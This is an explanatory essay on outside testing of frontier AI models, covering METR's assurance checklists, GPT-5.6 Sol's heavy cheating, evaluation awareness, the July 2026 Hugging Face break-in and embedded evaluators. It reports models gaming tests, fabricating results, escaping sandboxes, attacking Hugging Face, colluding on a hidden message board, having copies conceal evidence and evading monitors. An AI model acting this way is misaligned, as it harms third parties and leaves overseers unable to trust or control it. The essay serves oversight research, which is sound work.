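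Outsiders can also review the developer's tests instead of running their own. Before releasing gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download, OpenAI trained them to be as dangerous as it could, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few outside groups have the equipment or skill to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI showed outside assessors its methods and results, and changed its procedure in response to their advice. A review like this avoids duplicating expensive work, but the reviewers depend on the data that the developer shows them. It can also take time, and this one lasted several weeks.

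### Autumn 2026

Testing windows have lengthened for some evaluators but not others. METR had about a week with the models released in February 2025, two to three weeks with several later that year, and ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. UK AISI's access to new Claude models has been less reliable, with eight days for Opus 4.5 and three working days for Opus 4.6. It later tested Mythos 5, but Anthropic declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which draws on another Financial Times report.

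Ticong does not explain why Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 differently. Weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during cyber tests, and Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations. Britain's Cabinet Office said UK AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic.

OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release on September 3, but again in limited time. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, its highest risk category. UK AISI tested how well people could monitor the model by reading its written reasoning. It found that, without writing anything down, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could also follow instructions about what its reasoning should contain in 93% of cases, up from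 48%.

Both abilities could help a model hide a plan, but UK AISI did not directly test whether Astra could evade a monitor. The institute had not completed its agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, and it said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. OpenAI ran its own agentic tests and found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to try. The system card therefore contains no completed outside test of whether Astra can evade monitors.

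Some testers now start much earlier. Anthropic had nearly seven weeks to respond to METR's conclusions about Claude Mythos 5.2 before releasing the model, far longer than OpenAI had after METR tested o1-preview. However, METR's conclusions about Mythos were based on an older snapshot of the model.

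## METR's questionnaires and the tests of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Even a tester with enough time and the right version of a model can misread the results. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, that it deliberately underperformed, or that the developer's engineers know a better way to use it. To tell these apart, testers often need facts about the model's training that only the developer has. In 2025 METR therefore began asking for written assurances along with access, starting with GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August.

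### The assurance checklist

METR tested gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, for three weeks. It concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead them significantly about its abilities or sabotage their work, or to keep itself running outside human control. METR expected this to remain true after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5, according to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card.

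The main measurement was the model's 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length to find the length at which it crosses 50%. The horizon measures human working time, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes (95% confidence interval: 65 minutes to 4.5 hours), compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3.

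METR could take these results at face value only if certain things were true of the model and its development. It put them to the company in an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI published summarised examples of its answers:

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI stated |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information or make METR's results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. No training had directly pushed the model to hide or disguise misaligned reasoning. |
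| The model was unlikely to be far better than earlier ones at sandbagging or sabotaging research | The abilities METR measured fitted the trend from the growth in training compute. OpenAI had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume. |
| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance. |

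METR's own evidence would have been much weaker without these answers. An automated monitor read the model's reasoning in 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. That result would have meant little if OpenAI had penalised the model for writing about plans to sandbag. If OpenAI's staff had a private tool that made the model far more capable, METR's estimate of the time horizon would also have been too low. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers increased METR's confidence that neither the measured abilities nor the monitoring results were misleading.

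The public cannot read the checklist. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had redacted from its GPT-5 report: further details and the specific wording of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on August 1. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. The exact wording is still important, however. For example, whether a developer has "artificially" suppressed an ability depends on whether ordinary safety training counts as artificial suppression.

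METR could only partly check the answers. It could see that GPT-5's score fitted the trend, but not how OpenAI had trained the model. When METR used the checklist again, it wrote that it had not independently verified the statements and assumed they were true. An honest answer can also be wrong, because a developer may not know what its training did, as when Google accidentally penalised a model for the content of its reasoning. By contrast, FDA inspectors can check the records behind a drug sponsor's claims.

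The method also makes the tester more dependent on the developer, which could stop the tester from publishing conclusions that rely on confidential answers. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the report only for confidential material, and METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result of the review.

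### Waiting for answers in November 2025

METR's second use of the checklist was for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. METR also asked whether the model had easy opportunities to sabotage safety or security at OpenAI. OpenAI answered that it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and that the model could not perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. OpenAI also gave METR confidential information to check a forecast of how far its models might improve in six months. OpenAI had earlier said it knew of no technique that drastically improved performance, but now said it had shared any such technique with METR.

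METR's published timeline shows how late answers can use up the time available for a short test. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4 and sent the checklist the next day. OpenAI supplied a second checkpoint on November 7, answered the most critical questions on November 10, and said on November 11 that the second checkpoint was the final one. On November 12 it warned METR that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. Everything in the published report dates from after the warning, except results labeled as coming from the early checkpoint. METR therefore had about two days of a two-week evaluation to collect usable results on the final model before it sent the preliminary report.

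A developer could have dealt with much of this before the testing period began by answering the standing questions, naming the checkpoint it intended to release, and running a few known tasks through the tester's connection to see whether the scores looked normal. These steps are inferences from the timeline, and METR does not propose them as entry conditions.

### From one model to a whole company

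METR (2025) wrote that the GPT-5 assessment had inspired it to extend this kind of work across the industry. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which led to its first Frontier Risk Report. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR describes the information it used. The companies explained how they used and monitored AI agents internally, and privately reported incidents in which agents had misbehaved. They also stated that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible.

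METR learned enough about the models' architecture to conclude that each company's most capable model could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. This information was stronger than a statement of intent because it limits what a model can hide, whatever its training has taught it.

METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without people's knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR says its access let it state this without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. For this type of risk, it also considers periodic reviews of a company more promising than a review of each model at release.

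Such reviews could also save time on individual models, because facts about how a company monitors its agents don't have to be collected again for every release. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI only had to update its answers to key claims from the pilot questionnaire.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's new flagship model, which it previewed to a small group of partners on June 26, 2026. For the evaluation, METR received:

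- the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, without the usual safeguards
- the model's raw reasoning, where other testers might get only summaries
- a guide for outside assessors to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness
- the updated questionnaire answers.

OpenAI also shared benchmark scores and reports of internal incidents. METR therefore had the right version of the model and much better documents than most testers in the earlier cases. METR still could not measure Sol's capabilities because the model cheated too often.

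METR counts a run as cheating when the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested on its standard harness.

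METR normally marks such runs as failures. It also calculated the time horizon in two other ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

A made-up example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 20 hours. It solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is:

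Cheating counted as failure: 2 ÷ 10 = 20%

Cheating discarded: 2 ÷ 4 = 50%

Cheating counted as success: 8 ÷ 10 = 80%

On these results alone, its horizon would be below 20 hours by the first method, about 20 hours by the second and above 20 hours by the third. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves only four. With Sol, it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is absurdly high.

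METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate what a model can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting it as success gives credit for software skills that the model may not have. The choice mattered much less in the test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier. METR confirmed cheating in 14 of 385 runs, and counting those as successes raised the horizon from about 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, a factor of 1.4, compared with at least 24 for Sol.

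METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on the other benchmark scores, which came from OpenAI. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends heavily on OpenAI's own tests, which an outside measurement should have checked.

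### What an entry gate could have required

OpenAI could have told METR in advance how often Sol cheats. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) discloses that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. It also estimates how often Sol, in simulated internal coding work, would do something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. That rate was about 1 in 400 tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But this figure covers everything from deleting data to disabling monitoring, and it comes from everyday work. METR could not have learned from it how the model behaves on long, difficult tasks with a hidden answer.

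A useful disclosure would therefore give the cheating rate on tasks like the evaluator's, along with the prompts, the harness and some example runs. Prompts can make a large difference. OpenAI found that Sol overstepped more when its instructions emphasised persistence, and METR believes the exact wording of a task can also affect how often models cheat.

A trial run on the evaluator's own tasks would be more reliable, and it could be small. If a model cheats in 20% of attempts at long tasks, there is an 89% chance that it will cheat at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). The evaluator could then close the loopholes and rewrite unclear instructions before the main test. A trial is easy to run if an early checkpoint is available, though the final model may find loopholes that the early one missed.

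Trials also expose the evaluator's private tasks to the developer earlier. In November 2025, METR could read GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning only through a connection without "zero data retention", so the developer could keep copies of what passed through it. An evaluator might hesitate to send secret tasks this way, since the copies could end up in a later model's training data. The developer and evaluator should agree on data retention before the trial, as part of the gate.

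The third possibility is to build tasks that resist cheating. OpenAI describes several cyber tests that resist it better than a simple pass mark does. In ExploitGym, the model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a freshly generated secret code. An AI judge then checks that the model used the intended flaw and not a shortcut. In SEC-bench Pro, the model must find a flaw and use it to make the software fail. The test runs the same attack on repaired and newer versions of the software to help rule out an unrelated crash.

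Such checks can detect many shortcuts, but they are harder to add to some tasks than others. METR could stop a model from learning about hidden tests by giving no feedback on intermediate submissions. But an honest programmer would also use that feedback, so METR might have to time people on the task again without it before calculating a time horizon.

A high cheating rate is a reason to prepare a different test, so these conditions should not include a maximum rate to qualify for outside testing. Such a limit would have kept METR from testing Sol and delayed one of its most important findings.

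### Readiness of the evaluator's own tests

Problems in a test can come from the evaluator as well as the developer. When METR reviewed failed runs by an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found that some tasks were ambiguous or needed tools that the model didn't have. Removing seven such tasks raised the final model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon also rose by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models was sound even though both scores were too low. METR cautions that reviewing only failures biases the correction upwards.

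OpenAI found similar faults in its own tests. It dropped one set of research problems before the GPT-5.6 release, partly because it found that some could not be solved under the test conditions.

A test can also be too easy. To find the longest time horizon its task set could measure, METR combined the results of all the agents it had tested, taking the best performance on each task. This imaginary agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or more than 15 without the seven faulty tasks. METR calls the result biased upwards, because the method picks whichever agent was luckiest on each task. The best real models at the time were far below it. For Sol, METR used a newer version of the tasks, but an estimate of 270 hours was still well outside the range in which METR trusts those tasks. An evaluator could run this check before each new model arrives, and write longer tasks if the previous model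 had come close to the limit.

Evaluators also need to try both the developer's harness and their own on a few tasks before the real test begins, so that they know which to use. An unsuitable harness makes a model appear less capable than it is, so OpenAI had good reason to supply a Codex guide, but the developer's harness is not always better. In METR's preliminary tests in November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of less than an hour with Codex, far below its result with METR's own harness. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different kind of work.

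### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness makes good internal results less convincing, just as it made Apollo's results on Claude Sonnet 4.5 harder to interpret. This limits the value of requiring good internal results before an external test, a requirement that otherwise seems reasonable because developers can run far more tests than outsiders can.

GPT-5 also showed such awareness. In one run it correctly identified its environment as a particular METR challenge, though in others it guessed wrong. It sometimes changed its approach to suit the kind of test it inferred. Apollo Research ran more than 4,600 samples and found deceptive actions in about 4% of them, compared with 8% for o3. GPT-5 was less likely to mention being tested in runs where it deceived, which suggests that it behaved better when it suspected a test. OpenAI treats this as evidence only of a correlation, and the model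 often still schemed after considering that it might be in a test.

The effect could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test runs, recognises the test in 60% of them, and always behaves well when it does. All the misbehaviour then comes from the other 40%, so its rate when it suspects nothing is:

2% ÷ 0.4 = 5%

If it recognised 95% of tests, the same 2% would imply a rate of 40%. Real models are less consistent than this, and investigators can count only cases where a model mentions the test in its reasoning or answer.

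OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. When a model does this openly, OpenAI suggests treating the test much like one whose answers the model saw in training. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Sol did so slightly more than GPT-5.5, most noticeably in impossible coding tasks. Transformer reports that, in Apollo's tests, Sol mentioned being tested far less than GPT-5.5 did. Both findings can be true, since the tests differed and a model can think about its grade without mentioning the test. But Apollo's result is hard to interpret, because Sol may have been worse at recognising tests or may have recognised them without mentioning it.

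OpenAI's best answer so far is deployment simulation, which takes real conversations with an earlier model and has the new one write the next turn, so the situation looks like ordinary use. OpenAI found hardly any metagaming in these simulations. Coding work is harder to imitate because the model uses tools, and another AI system must invent the tools' responses. When a copy of Sol was given a real record and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the imitation were perfect. Outside evaluators cannot easily repeat this method without access to users' conversations, so a developer could reasonably include the results in the documents it hands over.

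By late 2026, UK AISI's tests had shown that GPT-6 Astra could control its written reasoning much better than Sol could. This suggests that Astra could keep the thought that it is being tested out of its reasoning if it had a motive to, though the tests did not measure how often it recognises a test. Such results depend strongly on the test. In UK AISI's tests, Sol followed instructions about its reasoning 48% of the time. When OpenAI used its own set of instructions, Sol complied only 1.3% of the time when its reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

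### When fewer visible faults are a reason for concern

METR found Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. This suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR credited OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, monitoring internal use extensively, and sharing the incidents it found.

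METR then warned that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had reported incidents that gave some grounds for this, including some in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR would find both many faults and few faults significant, but its view is not impossible to refute, because its concern is about improvements that nobody can explain. If a developer removes the loopholes that rewarded cheating in training, and cheating then falls, the improvement has a plausible cause. If cheating falls after the developer has trained the model against whatever its monitors caught, the model may have become better at avoiding the monitors. An outside tester sees the same low rate in both cases. METR says a traditional test before release cannot distinguish them,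 because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

The question became practical within three months. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most intelligent and aligned system yet but admitted that it was better at hiding. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card to explain that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting, and that readers should weigh that absence against the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. The company also clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training, which helps readers judge whether the model could have learned to pass them.

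In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR now offers to analyse a developer's internal incidents and examine whether the developer's training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. For an entry gate, this suggests asking the developer for a history of each major fault, including how often it occurred, what the developer changed in training, and whether the developer used the same monitor to train the model and to confirm the fix.

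## The Hugging Face break-in and the case for earlier outside access

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking skills got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Outside testers in the earlier cases mostly worked on models about to go on sale, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, this attack came mainly from a research model kept for internal use. The company calls the attack the most severe activity of this kind it has found from its models.

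### Six days in July

The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test that uses an AI judge to catch shortcuts. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), they inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test. They broke into its systems and took information that helped them score higher.

OpenAI dates the incident to July 7–13. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an unusually automated attack and had reported it to the police without knowing who was behind it. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible, although no law required it to. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that for several days OpenAI's staff did not know the attack was happening.

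The scale became clear only in late August. OpenAI had let three outsiders work on its premises for a total of six days: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They published their findings on August 26 as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents, each in a separate environment, had been using an unauthorised message board. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents developed a cheat for the whole of ExploitGym within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept it.

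About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Earlier accounts had suggested that one or two agents attacked the company.

Booth calls the breach serious but says its immediate consequences were limited, and that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more damage. OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies (ones their developers did not intend) because the tasks were hard.

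Smaller escapes had happened before. The day before it disclosed the attack, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down another internal deployment that had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Anthropic discovered that a Mythos model had gained unauthorised access when the model emailed a researcher. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

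### Containment as a condition for dangerous tests

Most readiness criteria protect the testers' time and the quality of their results. If the documents are incomplete, a developer and an evaluator can agree to go ahead and accept a weaker test, but they cannot accept the risk of an escape on behalf of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test and did not know about it.

Drug regulation similarly distinguishes the safety of participants, which the FDA checks in every phase, from the quality of the science. By the same logic, containment should be a condition for every test of a dangerous ability, including those a developer runs with its own staff. The other criteria could apply only to expensive rounds of outside testing.

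Containment also has to include monitoring. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitors what agents do on Codex. Models under evaluation, however, ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. Agents trying to score well on a hacking test had more reason to misbehave than agents on Codex, but they had less supervision.

It is harder to say how strict the condition can be. Developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), and researchers doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents. The OpenAI employee said it was "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety contractor at OpenAI who is now at the AI Now Institute, thinks developers have not tried hard enough. She used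 to audit nuclear power plant systems, which often have no physical connection to the internet, and she says OpenAI's environment was never truly sealed.

Both views can be right, because a developer may be unable to contain some future model and still be able to improve its defences a lot now. If a gate required proof that escape was impossible, nobody could run a dangerous test, and developers would lose their main way of finding out how dangerous a model is. A more practical gate would require a complete list of the environment's connections to other systems, live monitoring of the test itself, and a person on duty with the authority to stop it. The developer should also write down beforehand what would make that person stop the test and whom they would warn. The staff at Rennes had no such rule for when to stop dosing. These requirements are inferences from the Hugging Face break-in,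 not part of any published standard.

A developer could learn from the London trial, which left only ten minutes between volunteers, by running a handful of agents for a day and reading what they did before starting hundreds more. In July the cheating began within hours, so a one-day test might have revealed it. But a handful of agents might have behaved better than 1,200 did, because much of the trouble came from agents sharing their work.

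An outside evaluator that runs hacking tests on its own computers has to meet the same condition, which a small non-profit may not be able to do. Working on the developer's premises would solve that problem if the developer's environment were secure, but that environment failed in July.

### How a gate can keep outsiders away

The incident also supports an argument against entry gates. METR had made the basic case in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Companies test cars, toys and medical devices before selling them because these products mainly endanger their users. But a powerful AI model can do harm before it has any customers. Thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue goals nobody gave it while the company uses it internally.

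METR added that training a model is harder to reverse than releasing it. A company can withdraw a model from the public or stop using it, but thieves can still steal the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Governments require strong security for research on dangerous pathogens long before anyone uses the results, and METR wanted the same for powerful AI. It asked developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, at the latest. METR called testing before release "likely a necessary measure" but considered it insufficient.

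METR was criticising reliance on late tests and did not discuss entry gates, but its argument matters for gates because it weakens the comparison with drugs. If a sponsor takes longer to finish its application for a new drug, the delay costs money and makes patients wait, but it exposes nobody to the drug. An AI model may already be writing code and running experiments inside the company while outsiders wait for it to be ready, so a delay can mean more use without outside scrutiny.

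In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 29, 2026), Apollo Research applied this argument to the break-in. It wrote that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo gives three general limits of such tests: some of the worst risks arise during internal use, many risks depend as much on a company's controls and procedures as on the model, and models increasingly recognise that they are being tested.

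The first two points fit the July incident well. The main model involved was for internal use only, so outsiders may never have had a release candidate to test. Even a perfect remote test of the model would have missed the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment and monitoring.

But earlier access would not necessarily have prevented the attack, and when Apollo made the argument it was hoping to become an embedded evaluator, which works inside a developer with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), from the research centre GovAI, provides some independent support. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. An evaluator at OpenAI that spring could have asked which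 systems the monitors covered and learned that the company did not monitor evaluations by default. OpenAI might still not have acted on the answer, since some of its staff already knew that models had escaped before.

Requiring developers to fix known faults before outside testing starts also gives them a way to avoid scrutiny. A company whose model behaves badly has a respectable reason to delay the testing, and the worse the model behaves, the longer the company can delay, while its own staff keep using the model.

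A strict readiness requirement would have prevented the investigation of the break-in. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and that they had far too much material to read. Reading 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take about 580 hours, while three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They would not have met any sensible list of readiness criteria, yet they gave the public its first independent account of what the agents in the break-in had done. After a serious incident, outsiders should be able to start at once and fill gaps in their readiness later.

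### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". On September 18 more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for:

- evaluators that are independent of the company and have full editorial control
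- several evaluating organisations with different expertise, which are free to disagree in public
- openness about methods, findings and terms of access
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding
- the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including candid one-to-one talks with staff.

The Forum would let companies redact reports only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

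On the same day, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. The letter says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so whether it meets this condition depends on how much of that work involves Anthropic's models.

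The first large team came from METR. On October 15, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR staff employee-like access. It said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. Outsiders can examine that material and tell the public what they conclude. Six METR employees now have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

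OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organisations, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside them. METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. METR chooses what to investigate within that run. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this makes its role look a lot like contract work.

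The terms of three of these arrangements differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Comparable to an employee's | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, plus selected alignment tests and records |
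| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports, with restrictions on what employees say | One public report, on released models only |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, including evidence | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |

### The limits on Apollo and Transluce

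Apollo Research will study whether models try to subvert the methods meant to keep them, or their successors, under control. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice. The team will answer the first question before turning to the other three.

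OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, a right it calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential to the agreement.

Conversations with employees are the weakest part of the arrangement. OpenAI keeps a list of staff it has approved to talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

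Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If Apollo can't see the logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the remark, readers will learn only that OpenAI refused to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. This is still better than silence, because readers could see repeated refusals.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also criticised the lack of access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise.

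Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like". *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, sets out the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access. Transluce receives computing, equipment and workspace from OpenAI but no other compensation, and it will report which requests OpenAI granted and refused. A fuller assessment should follow in early 2027.

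Transluce will study at least one internal-only model but cannot publish any results about it. The break-in came mainly from an internal-only model. If Transluce found another such model preparing something similar, it could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted report, but not the public. The right to redact "other non-public information" is also much broader than the AI Evaluator Forum's list, because almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public.

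Readers may not see the evidence even under looser publication terms. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which NPR reports caused concern in the field. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, much as METR had to trust OpenAI's answers to its questionnaires.

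Charnock and colleagues propose stronger terms than any of the OpenAI pilots offer. Evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. They would receive any information they asked for unless the company gave them a specific reason for refusing. A senior employee would be accountable for responding to the findings, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board. The evaluations would cover at least how the company monitors its internal agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned.

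The proposal also describes the drawbacks of having evaluators work in a company's offices. They will see trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and may uncover misconduct that leads to lawsuits. Their work also takes up employees' time. The company can limit these problems by vetting evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated projects and making them wait before they join a competitor.

### Watching early and testing later

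A possible compromise is to let outsiders observe from the start and keep the readiness gate for expensive tests aimed at a particular danger. Observers would read training records, incident reports and monitoring logs during development. They would not need a finished checkpoint, since one of their tasks would be to see how the model changed. Expert red teams would arrive later, once the model, its documents and the test environment were ready. Charnock and colleagues similarly recommend continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or important changes, but they do not propose a readiness gate for those investigations.

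The compromise addresses much of METR's and Apollo's objection. A developer could no longer refuse outsiders access on the grounds that a model was unfinished or badly behaved. Outsiders could also check the developer's claim that a model was not ready for the red team, which they cannot do at present.

Observation needs preparation, but mostly once per company rather than once per model. Transluce had to agree terms and have its staff approved before its six weeks began. An established team can also respond to an incident sooner, because its members already have access and know the systems. Apollo, discussing outside assessments of training runs, concedes that developers know far more about their own training than outsiders can feasibly learn. A team that stayed for a year could narrow that gap, which a new team can hardly do in two weeks.

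But observation also requires scarce experts. Apollo's pilot takes six people for four months, or 24 person-months. If a typical targeted test takes three people two weeks (1.5 person-months), the same effort would be enough for 16 tests. Embedding a team like this at every frontier developer would leave fewer experts for the targeted tests that the gate is supposed to make worthwhile. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

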